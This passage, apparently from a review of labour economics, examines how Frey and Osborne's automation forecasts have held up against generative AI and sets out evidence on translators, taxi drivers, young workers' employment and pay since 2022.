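FEPS found Frey's proposals, such as relocation vouchers and retraining, too narrow. These help people adapt to the machines firms choose to build, but FEPS wanted governments to also influence which machines firms build. It pointed to the economic historian Carlota Perez, who has stressed how much public policy shaped earlier industrial revolutions, and gave the New Deal as an example.

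## How has generative AI changed Frey's view of what machines cannot do?

Because of generative AI, Frey now thinks machines can do much of the social and creative work that people do at a screen. He still expects people to keep work that depends on meeting others in person, coping with unpredictable surroundings or producing something truly new. He also expects AI to cut the pay of skilled workers more than the number of jobs. Later evidence supports him best on physical work and personal contact, but AI agents have made much of his argument that AI needs step-by-step human guidance outdated.

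In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023; journal version February 2024), Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated how much work machines would soon be able to do. In 2013 they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk. By 2023, large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, could write essays and computer code. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers in a simulated bar exam. Frey and Osborne suspected that such models were partly repeating answers from their training data, but they reconsidered each bottleneck.

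### What they conceded and what they kept

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need only a large database of human jokes and a way to measure how good its own were. By 2023, engineers had both. When asked for a scene in which the sitcom character Jerry Seinfeld struggles with a sorting algorithm, ChatGPT had George remark that even a monkey could learn it and Jerry reply, "Well, I'm not a monkey, I'm a comedian."

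Frey and Osborne conceded that AI might now replace people in many virtual settings. Their rule of thumb was that machines can potentially automate any task people can do remotely. They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to vanish. They did not extend this rule to in-person work, because "LLMs don't have bodies" and people trust those they have met. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and venture capitalists who could not meet founders during the pandemic relied on partners they already knew. These examples show that personal trust matters, but neither compares a person with a machine.

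Their other reason was that language models make things up. Google's Bard chatbot gave a false answer about a space telescope in its first video demonstration, and the share price of Google's parent company fell sharply. Firms would therefore keep people in charge of their most valuable relationships. Amazon, for example, gave large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI to bargain over smaller contracts.

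On creativity, Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could recombine existing ideas, sometimes brilliantly. A software developer had asked ChatGPT to explain, in the style of the King James Bible, how to remove a peanut-butter sandwich from a video recorder. The answer was impressively written, but it advised pushing a knife in beside the sandwich. Frey and Osborne thought AI might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. They also could not imagine what prompt would have produced Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal that he presented as art. AI does best when people can specify in advance what counts as success, as they can in a game that keeps score, but nobody can do that for a work unlike any before it. They also cited a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had high potential financial value but were generally less novel than people's.

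Frey and Osborne changed their minds least about physical work. Better computer vision had made more perception tasks automatable, but they still expected robots to work mainly in structured places such as warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings. Electric street lighting eliminated the lamplighter's job without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. They used this example against economists who estimate automation by counting the tasks that machines can do, because that method would have made lamplighters look safe. This is a good objection, but it applies to any estimate that starts from how people do a job today, including, to some extent, their own 2013 labels.

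They also gave a new reason for the limits on automating physical work, which is that mistakes can do serious harm. A fatal crash cannot be undone, unlike a false reference that a student can delete, so they expected AI to spread more slowly in driving than in customer service.

In 2013, a bottleneck meant an ability that machines lacked, approximated by nine O\*NET variables. By 2023, much of the argument was about how often machines make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are, which none of the nine variables measures. This kind of limit weakens gradually as error rates fall. It also depends partly on how much risk employers and regulators will accept, which the 2013 estimate deliberately left out.

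### "Not yet an automation technology"

Frey and Osborne called it a mistake to think of generative AI, in its current form, as an automation technology. They noted that a person had to write the prompt, choose among the results and usually edit them, and they thought much of the creativity lay in the prompting and selection. Frey told Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that he did not expect the bottlenecks to last indefinitely but thought they were still relevant. He and Osborne declined to give a new figure to replace the 47 per cent.

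Their forecasts do not fully fit this description, because they also expected automation to eliminate the jobs of telemarketers, forklift drivers and copy editors. They seem to have meant that generative AI would first make the work easier in most occupations.

They acknowledged that making a job easier can be a step towards eliminating it, again using the example of lamplighters. The first electric street lights each had a switch, which made the job so simple that children could do it on the way to school. Soon afterwards, operators controlled the lights from substations, and towns needed few lamplighters.

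Frey and Osborne did not expect a similar "substation moment" for generative AI in the near future. Developers had already trained models on so much text that they could not increase the amount many times over, and AI-written material was making the web a worse source. Training on computer-generated data could damage a model. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and investors might not keep paying for larger models. Frey and Osborne concluded that current language models might already be close to the limit of what they could do.

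### More competitors, lower pay

Frey and Osborne raised the prospect of more competition for work rather than mass job loss. They noted that satellite navigation had let people drive for Uber without knowing a city's streets, and asked whether language models might become "a GPS for language". If so, more people could write, design or program adequately, and they would undercut those who had spent years learning to do it well.

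They expected average workers to gain the most because language models learn mainly from ordinary writing. Training a model takes far more text than experts alone have written, so the model tends towards average human performance and competes with average talent rather than with stars.

Early experiments fit the pattern they expected. Programmers using GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 56 per cent faster, and those with less experience gained the most. Steele and Cruz, in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe two other experiments. In one, ChatGPT helped 453 marketers and grant writers write faster and better, and the weaker writers benefited more. In the other, which involved 5,000 people at a call centre, AI-generated scripts raised the number of calls resolved per hour by 14 per cent, and lower-skilled staff again gained more. These experiments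 show that AI narrows the gap in performance, but not that newcomers enter the occupation or that pay falls.

Whether pay falls depends on how much more customers spend. Suppose 100 skilled writers each produce ten articles a month and sell them for $200 each, earning $2,000. AI then lets each of them produce 12 articles and allows 50 novices to produce ten each, which raises the total from 1,000 articles to 1,700. If customers still spend $200,000 in total, the price falls to about $118 and a skilled writer earns about $1,410, or 29 per cent less. Skilled writers earn more than before only if total spending rises by more than about 42 per cent.

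Frey and Osborne doubted that spending on content would rise much. They asked how much more time people would spend on Netflix if it were cheaper and better, and answered "probably not that much", because there are only so many hours in a day. This argument is plausible for entertainment but less convincing for software, which firms buy to save money and which doesn't compete for people's leisure time.

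Steele and Cruz report a later argument by David Autor and Neil Thompson that makes the prediction more precise by distinguishing between the expert and inexpert tasks in an occupation. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and wages fall, as in Frey's account. If it takes over the inexpert tasks, fewer people can do the remaining work and their wages rise. An accountant whose software handles only data entry may therefore earn more.

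Frey and Osborne also expected resistance to generative AI. Taxi drivers had blocked streets in London, and protests had slowed Uber's spread in some places, including Germany. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters and actors went on strike together for the first time in over sixty years, partly over generative AI. Frey and Osborne thought white-collar workers might slow the technology down because they have more political influence than the factory workers whom robots replaced. This extends the argument of *The Technology Trap* to professionals.

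### What happened to taxi drivers

The taxi comparison rests on a study that Frey wrote with two colleagues. Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, used the fact that Uber reached American cities in different years. For the 50 largest metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2015, they estimated:

y_it = α_i + θ_t + δ × Uber_it + γX_it + ε_it

Here y is the logarithm of drivers' earnings or hours in city i and year t, and Uber is 1 once it arrives in the city and 0 before. The terms α and θ remove permanent differences between cities and nationwide changes from year to year, X covers local conditions such as unemployment, and δ is the effect of Uber's arrival.

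In this 2017 draft, hourly earnings fell by up to 10 per cent among drivers on a payroll but rose by up to 10 per cent among the self-employed. Total hours did not fall. The estimated hours of self-employed drivers rose by almost half, though the margin of error includes zero. The published version, *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), reported that incumbent taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to other cities. The 2023 reappraisal cites that figure but does not mention the earlier draft's finding of gains among the self-employed.

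Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, pointed out that incumbent drivers are hard to identify in these data. About 80 per cent of drivers in the taxi industry were self-employed before Uber, so the payroll figures omit most of them. The figures for all drivers combine existing taxi drivers with new Uber drivers.

Abraham and colleagues used tax records to follow the same people over time. They took everyone who had worked as a self-employed taxi or limousine driver in both 2009 and 2010 and grouped them by whether they had earned more or less than $12,000 from driving in 2010. The table shows the changes their estimates imply for a city where Uber had operated for four years.

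| Type of city | Low earners: yearly chance of leaving the trade | Low earners: annual earnings | High earners: annual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on taxi numbers | +6.6 points | −$640 | −$1,200 |
| Taxi numbers limited | +4.4 points | About the same | −$410 |
| New York | +1.4 points | +$920 | +$920 |

The earnings figures cover drivers who stayed in the trade and are in 2015 dollars, after expenses. High earners in cities without limits on taxi numbers lost almost 7 per cent of their 2010 earnings. Their chance of leaving the trade hardly changed in any city. New York limited taxi numbers too, but it also made Uber drivers meet demanding requirements, so fewer newcomers could compete.

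These results support Frey on entry and pay. Each year after Uber arrived, the rate at which people took up driving rose by about 70 per cent of its average. Experienced drivers in unprotected markets earned less, and the true loss may be larger than 7 per cent, because the tax records do not show hours and some drivers may have worked longer to keep up their income.

The results fit less well with Frey and Osborne's statement that Uber did not mean fewer jobs. The industry gained drivers overall, but many existing drivers with low earnings left. Their chance of leaving paid work rose by about three-quarters as much as their chance of leaving the taxi trade, which suggests that only a minority of those pushed out found other work. Many of the new jobs also brought in little money. People who started driving in 2016 earned an average of $2,110 from it that year, and three-quarters of them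 also had a wage or salary.

### Does the comparison carry over?

The taxi studies measure the effects of Uber's arrival. Uber reduced the value of knowing the streets, but its app also matched drivers with passengers more efficiently and let newcomers avoid limits on taxi numbers. Neither study separates these effects, so the 7 and 10 per cent figures don't measure how pay changes when a skill loses its value.

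Writers and programmers could fare worse than taxi drivers, because clients can buy text or code from anywhere in the world, while passengers need a driver in the same city. Abraham and colleagues warned that online work in a national or international market might affect workers very differently. People in licensed professions may do better, at least for a time. AI may help an amateur draft a contract, but anyone who needs representation in court still has to hire a lawyer, much as New Yorkers still had to use drivers who met the city's requirements.

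The most important difference is that Uber's software could not drive, so every additional ride meant more work for drivers. If AI can complete a piece of writing or programming by itself, skilled workers compete with the software as well as with the novices who use it, and cheaper output would not necessarily create jobs for either group. The comparison therefore holds only while each piece of work still requires a person.

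### Why newer rankings look so different

Frey and Osborne did not rate occupations again in 2023, but other researchers did. Most measured *exposure*, or how far AI could perform or assist with an occupation's tasks. The best-known early measure came from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), most of whose authors worked at OpenAI. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately applied this test to O\*NET's descriptions of work.

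Suppose an occupation has ten tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for three of them, and software built around the model could halve it for four more. The occupation's exposure is 30 per cent by the narrowest measure and 70 per cent by the widest. Eloundou and colleagues preferred a measure that gives the second group half weight, which puts exposure at 50 per cent.

The human raters put both mathematicians and writers at 100 per cent on the widest measure. In 2013, the probability of computerisation had been 0.047 for mathematicians and 0.038 for writers. Interpreters and translators, whose probability was 0.38 in 2013, scored 82 per cent on the preferred measure. Occupations that need little preparation, such as dishwashing, averaged only 6 per cent.

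The relationship between pay and exposure to automation has also reversed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.56 between the 2013 ratings and the logarithm of median wages, so better-paid occupations looked safer. Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the 2013 ratings were higher for jobs that people found less satisfying and meaningful, whereas language models can automate satisfying jobs just as well as others.

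Part of the reversal reflects a real change in technology. The occupations that looked safest in 2013 often involve working with text, which language models turned out to be good at producing. Many manual jobs had looked risky, but a language model cannot do physical tasks such as washing dishes without a robot.

The other part arises because the 2013 probability concerns whether machines could do all of a job, while exposure concerns how much of the job AI could speed up. If AI let a mathematician do every task in half the time, the job would be 100 per cent exposed, but the mathematician would still do every task. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly declined to distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. A high exposure score therefore does not by itself contradict a low 2013 probability.

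The 2013 ratings look much less outdated when the comparison includes robots as well as language models. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) found a negative correlation between the 2013 ratings and its index of exposure to language models, and attributed this to the older ratings' focus on robots and routine work. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which also covers physical work, found a positive correlation of 0.45 between the 2013 ratings and its overall measure.

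Some occupations rated highly exposed in 2013 still are, so the rankings have not simply reversed. Telemarketers are at or near the top of both the 2013 list and a version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores that measures full automation. Accountants, rated 0.94 in 2013, scored 100 per cent when GPT-4 applied the widest measure. After controlling for pay and seven other measures of technology, Eloundou and colleagues found that an occupation rated 1 in 2013 was only about four percentage points less exposed than one rated 0.

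These scores depend on judgement too. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their raters knew language models well but often did not know the occupations. On the preferred measure, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed about two-thirds of the time.

Newer measures are based on what people use AI for. Steele and Cruz analysed 1.9 million queries to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week of August 2025, together with data on ChatGPT. About 85 per cent of the tasks in O\*NET had no Claude queries. Massenkoff and McCrory combine Claude usage with Eloundou and colleagues' judgement of what is feasible. Their measure gives the average occupation a score of 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the tasks that a language model could supposedly automate fully. The gap suggests that exposure scores from 2023 were well above actual use two years later, although many people use other AI systems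 for other work.

Frey and Osborne's 2023 rule about remote work fits the newer rankings better than their 2013 ratings do. Steele and Cruz cite a study of four English-speaking countries in which the correlation between jobs that people can do remotely and jobs that generative AI can do was 0.7.

### Originality that others can check

Frey and Osborne's example of machine originality was the board game Go, where success is easy to define. In 2016 AI beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one and played some novel moves. In 2023 an amateur, with help from a computer, beat a Go program by using tactics absent from its training. Frey and Osborne concluded that nobody could be sure AI would cope with new circumstances.

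Mathematicians, whom the 2013 paper rated low risk because their work is creative, are a hard case for this argument. Mathematics has the clear measure of success that *Fountain* lacked. A proof is either valid or not, and software can often check it, so searching for one is somewhat like playing Go. The 2013 paper treated originality as protection for a range of occupations, but by the 2023 reasoning it should offer little protection where others can check the result. Only originality that nobody knows how to score in advance would still protect workers, and it covers far fewer jobs and is difficult to test.

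In the 2025 data that Steele and Cruz examined, thinking creatively ranked high among the activities for which people used both Claude and ChatGPT. This shows that people find AI useful for creative work, but not whether the original ideas came from the machine or from the person who prompted it.

### Physical and social work

Of the three bottlenecks, physical work in unpredictable surroundings has remained the strongest barrier to automation. Anthropic's 2026 study of robots found that they could perform most physical tasks, but mostly in limited settings. This is close to what Frey and Osborne expected, and it suggests that a job's setting may protect workers more than the movements the job requires.

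The evidence on social intelligence is more mixed. Steele and Cruz found that people often used Claude for teaching and advising, which the 2013 model would have linked to social intelligence. Users generally kept control of these tasks and had Claude improve a draft or explain an idea. They rarely used Claude or ChatGPT for negotiating, caring for others or coordinating a team. This fits Frey's distinction between work at a screen and work in person, although low use does not prove that the technology cannot do these tasks.

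### What agents have overtaken

By late 2026, AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2023, Frey and Osborne had described a person writing a prompt, selecting an answer and editing it. Much programming no longer works that way. They had also suggested that language models might already be near their limit, which proved wrong over the next three years.

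In 2025, users left the task largely or entirely to Claude in about 40 per cent of queries in its ordinary app and 70 per cent of those sent through the interface businesses use to build it into their own software. The phrase "not yet an automation technology" was already out of date, particularly for business use, although Claude itself classified the queries and delegating a task is not the same as automating a job.

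Frey and Osborne can still defend their forecast on its wording. They said the scope for automation was unlikely to grow much "merely through scaling existing models", and they allowed for major breakthroughs. If the gains since then came from new training methods, the forecast has not strictly failed. But it did not indicate how likely a breakthrough was or how soon one might come, so it was of little use to a programmer who wanted to know in 2023 whether their job would change.

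Frey has kept his argument about scaling. In an April 2026 World Economic Forum interview, *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity*, he discussed how AI's "era of scaling" is ending. He also still held in 2025 that most uses of generative AI need a person to oversee them. Agents' work on day-long software tasks has not refuted that, because somebody has to decide what the agent should do and whether to accept the result. But one person may be able to oversee several agents, so the need for oversight protects fewer jobs than a need for someone to guide every step would.

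Frey's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In his 2026 essay for Social Europe, he describes the bottleneck as the time people need to check what machines produce, and no longer as an ability that machines lack.

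## What has AI done to employment since 2022?

Total employment in the United States has kept growing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and studies of the whole economy have found no widespread job losses from AI. The most worrying sign is that firms have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused, partly because the job market in these occupations began to weaken before ChatGPT. There is less evidence on pay, and it is mixed.

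Frey claims that machines will replace some occupations, that others will pay less because they become easier to enter, and that one generation can suffer while the overall figures look healthy. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

### Google Translate and translators

Frey's own evidence is about an older kind of AI. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation service as an app. They compared local interest in Google Translate with changes in the number of translators and interpreters.

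The app became available everywhere at once, so a before-and-after comparison would mix its effect with the effects of everything else that changed after 2010. But people used it much more in some areas than in others. If translator employment grew more slowly where use rose fastest, a nationwide trend cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have affected every area.

Local trends could still distort the result. A city that gains many immigrants may need more translators and also use the app more, which would hide some of the app's effect. A city short of translators may turn to the app, which would exaggerate the effect. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the app but does not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo regressions, which look for an effect where there should be none. Both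 checks supported the original result.

According to lecture notes on Coconote, each 1 per cent increase in the use of machine translation reduced growth in translator employment by about 0.7 percentage points. In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey estimated that machine translation resulted in about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

These are mostly jobs that were never created, not dismissals. In the BLS figures, the number of translators grew by 49 per cent between 2008 and 2018, so for much of the period the app was slowing growth in an expanding occupation. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth became very slow around 2010 and that translators' share of US employment has since fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak. The two accounts of the 2010s differ, but both are compatible with the finding that there would have been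 more translators without the app.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey also examined millions of job advertisements. Where people used machine translation more, employers asked less often for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering. For a receptionist or a sales assistant, a second language is one skill among several, so machine translation can make that skill less valuable without threatening the job. Frey says satellite navigation had a similar effect on the value of taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets.

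*Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* compared languages instead of cities. When Google introduced neural machine translation, it covered only some languages. The number of translation jobs in those languages dropped considerably on a large freelancing platform, and standardised work was affected more than creative work. Local immigration or trade would not easily explain that pattern, so the two studies together are good evidence that machine translation replaced some human work.

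Customers do not seem to have made up for this by spending much more. Frey says the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or about 10 per cent. Unless those figures are already adjusted for inflation, the industry grew by less than consumer prices did. But translation is an unusually favourable case for Frey, because the machine does the occupation's central task. Most of the period also came before generative AI.

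### Fewer jobs for people aged 22 to 25

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later with data up to June 2026. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 onward. They divided occupations into fifths using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

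From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would now be at 110 per cent of the 2022 level instead of 89 per cent. Since 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a shortfall of 19 per cent. By the same measure, it was 15 per cent in July 2025. (Their first version gave 13 per cent, but that came from a regression that adjusted for each firm's circumstances, so the rise from 13 to 19 overstates how much the gap has grown.)

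Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. If customers had simply stopped wanting what these occupations produce, employment of these older workers should have fallen too.

The decline occurred because firms became less likely to hire young people in exposed occupations, while the rate at which such workers left their jobs fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to distinguish automation, where AI does a task for someone, from use that helps a person do the task. The decline was concentrated in occupations with more automation. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation measure. This gap shrank steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 50. There was no similar decline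 where people used AI mainly for help, and this contrast is the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

These results fit the idea that one generation can lose out while total employment holds up. They also fit Frey's 2026 warning that firms which hire fewer juniors will later lack experts. They fit less well with his 2023 argument that AI makes entry easier. Beginners gained the most from AI in the experiments he and Osborne cited, which might lead firms to hire more of them, but the firms in these payroll records hired fewer. New competitors could still be entering as freelancers, whom the records do not cover.

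Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the employment changes they report. To test other explanations, they measured how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, and then controlled for other occupational characteristics. This comparison uses firms observed since 2018.

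| Characteristics held constant | Gap in growth (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for education reduces the gap the most, by roughly half, but this result is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But generative AI may affect graduates because it is good at what people learn from books and courses. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect.

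The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, and the margin of error on the survey estimate includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar gaps, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain some of the difference. The decline looks real in office-based industries, but the data do not support applying the 19 per cent figure to young workers across the country.

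### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that conditions in these jobs began to worsen too early for ChatGPT to have been the cause. Morgan Frank also led the 2023 study that compared unemployment risk with the 2013 ratings. For the 2026 paper, the researchers used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad occupational groups.

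People in highly exposed groups, such as computing, usually have a risk 20 to 80 per cent lower than those in groups with little exposure, such as construction. From early 2022 that advantage shrank quickly, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. The risk in the most exposed groups began to rise months before ChatGPT and then levelled off. If AI were the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted it.

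Frank and colleagues suggest several other causes:

- The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, in its steepest series of increases for four decades.
- Technology firms had hired unusually many people during the pandemic and were cutting back. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022.
- From the 2022 tax year, firms had to spread the cost of software developers' salaries over five years instead of deducting it at once.
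- The spread of remote and hybrid work changed which junior roles were worth filling.

They tested the role of interest rates with a model in which rates could affect occupations exposed to AI differently from others. In the model, the rise in rates accounted for most of the change in unemployment risk, and AI exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. When they left interest rates out, the effect of AI exposure looked large. Researchers who compare the years before and after ChatGPT without accounting for interest rates can therefore easily mistake the effects of rates for effects of AI.

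Unemployment records miss many graduates looking for a first job because they often cannot claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, and the shortfall appeared before ChatGPT was released. These graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the problem was not specific to AI.

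These results are strong evidence against dating AI's effect to November 2022, but weaker evidence that AI has not affected young workers since. The payroll study traces the decline to hiring, which unemployment claims hardly capture, and the LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024, 18 months before the payroll data do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the exposed occupations were losing ground before ChatGPT. They report that, relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, returned to its earlier level by late 2022, and then fell a further 17 points. A correction after a hiring boom explains the return to the earlier level but not the 17-point fall that followed.

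The two teams reach different conclusions about interest rates, and neither test is decisive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation responded to rate changes before 2020. That measure mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Frank and colleagues' model depends largely on a single rise in rates, which coincided with other changes. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall, so interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause of the recent decline.

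Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a conclusion closer to Frank's. They found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI had begun to fall relative to others before ChatGPT was released, and that advertisements for senior roles fell about as fast as those for junior roles. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen faster.

### What studies of firms and whole economies found

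A decade after Geoffrey Hinton's warning about radiologists, hospitals in the United States cannot find enough of them. The technology did not fail, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that regulators have cleared. But radiologists also check what they see against a patient's history, decide how urgent it is and sign the report. The article cites *Messy Jobs* (2026), in which Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue, as Autor did, that a machine can take over a task without taking over the job. Jobs such as translation, in which one task makes up most of the work, are more vulnerable.

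In 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution examined whether the mix of jobs people hold was changing unusually fast, as it should if AI were replacing whole occupations on a large scale. As Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*, they found no "discernible disruption" since ChatGPT's release, and most of the continuing shifts had begun by 2021. The researchers warned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the greater risk may come later, when firms redesign entire workflows to automate them. This is evidence against rapid replacement of whole jobs, but pay could fall or firms could turn away young applicants without changing the mix of occupations.

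Other research has found gains in employment. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using US data up to 2024, found that employment grew more in sectors with greater exposure to AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). An article in ProMarket reports that employment rose by about 4 per cent and wages also grew where AI needs a person to work with it, but that employment did not change significantly where AI can work alone. The gains fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity effect.

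Such sector totals can hide changes among beginners. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau used government records and found that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some of the decline may have begun earlier. Government records are more representative than data from the clients of ADP, a single payroll company, so the result for young workers in the ADP data is less likely to be peculiar to those clients.

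Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger came closer to measuring adoption. They compared firms that advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI with firms that did not, and found that from 2023 junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the other firms. This is a better design than comparing occupations by what AI might do in them. But firms that hire AI specialists may also differ in other ways that affect junior employment, and Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment across the firms studied had already levelled off in mid-2022.

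The Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair judgement about causes. The evidence that young people in AI-exposed occupations are having difficulties is stronger than the evidence about why.

### Has pay fallen?

Frey's 2023 argument is mainly about pay, so wage data are a more direct test of it than job numbers. If he is right, pay should be falling in skilled occupations where AI lets less skilled people do the work.

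Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this in base salaries. Young people's starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations at all ages, but the differences were small compared with the differences in employment. Base salaries leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations. Firms are also slow to cut salaries, so pay may respond later than hiring.

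Edlich and Slok (2026), of the asset manager Apollo, found the opposite combination in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's data on the tasks people bring to Claude. After 2023, occupations with high use had a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment.

The phrase appears to mean that pay is 6.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a salary of about $72,000. The other possible reading, that a 2 per cent annual pay rise became 1.87 per cent, would make the loss trivial.

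If that is right, the effect is large and supports Frey's claim that AI can reduce pay without reducing the number of jobs. The pattern of losses fits his argument less well, because he expected skilled professionals to lose from new competition. The loss was 24.3 per cent for service workers and 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while top earners had no significant loss. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large pay rises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, so a return to normal could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

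Research that links AI use to official pay records has found smaller effects or none. Frank and colleagues describe a second round of Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported their use. Users and non-users already earned different wages before ChatGPT, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. An American study found small positive effects on wages, and no fall in employment or job openings, in occupations that use generative AI more.

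The American result is the more direct evidence against Frey. If AI lets newcomers into an occupation and they push down its pay, workers there who never use AI lose as much as those who do. That loss could show up in a comparison between occupations, but it would not show up in a comparison of users and non-users within the same occupation.

Frank and colleagues' own data on graduates offer Frey some support. Before ChatGPT, graduates whose first jobs were more exposed to AI tended to earn more, but that advantage later shrank by roughly 70 per cent. However, a model estimated the salaries from job titles, employers and locations, so the change may reflect graduates getting different jobs rather than lower pay for the same jobs. Graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that AI affects also found work slightly faster after ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with those skills losing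 value.

AI has affected translators' work the longest. The Financial Times found that their pay relative to the national average peaked around 2010 and then declined. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that translators' wages dipped and then recovered. Both can be true if other workers' pay rose faster than translators' pay.

The clearest sign of easier entry would be falling pay in an occupation that more people are joining, as happened in some cities after Uber arrived. None of these studies has found this pattern for generative AI. The payroll data show fewer young entrants and little change in pay, while Edlich and Slok found lower pay but no growth in employment. Translators had less work and their relative pay fell, which looks more like replacement by a machine than competition from newcomers.

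### Why total employment cannot settle the question

Frey does not expect mass unemployment, so he would predict stable total employment. But stable employment does little to support him, because it would also occur if AI had no effect at all. A large and lasting fall in total employment would count against his present view.

A stable total also does not refute Frey's claim that particular groups lose, because those groups are small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. Exposed young workers were therefore less than 5.7 per cent of the sample. Their employment growth fell 21 percentage points behind that of less exposed young workers, a gap equal to at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample (0.057 × 0.21). Total employment in the sample grew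 by about 6 per cent over the same period, easily enough to hide a loss of that size. The 28,000 missing translator jobs would likewise be too few to notice in a national workforce of more than 150 million.

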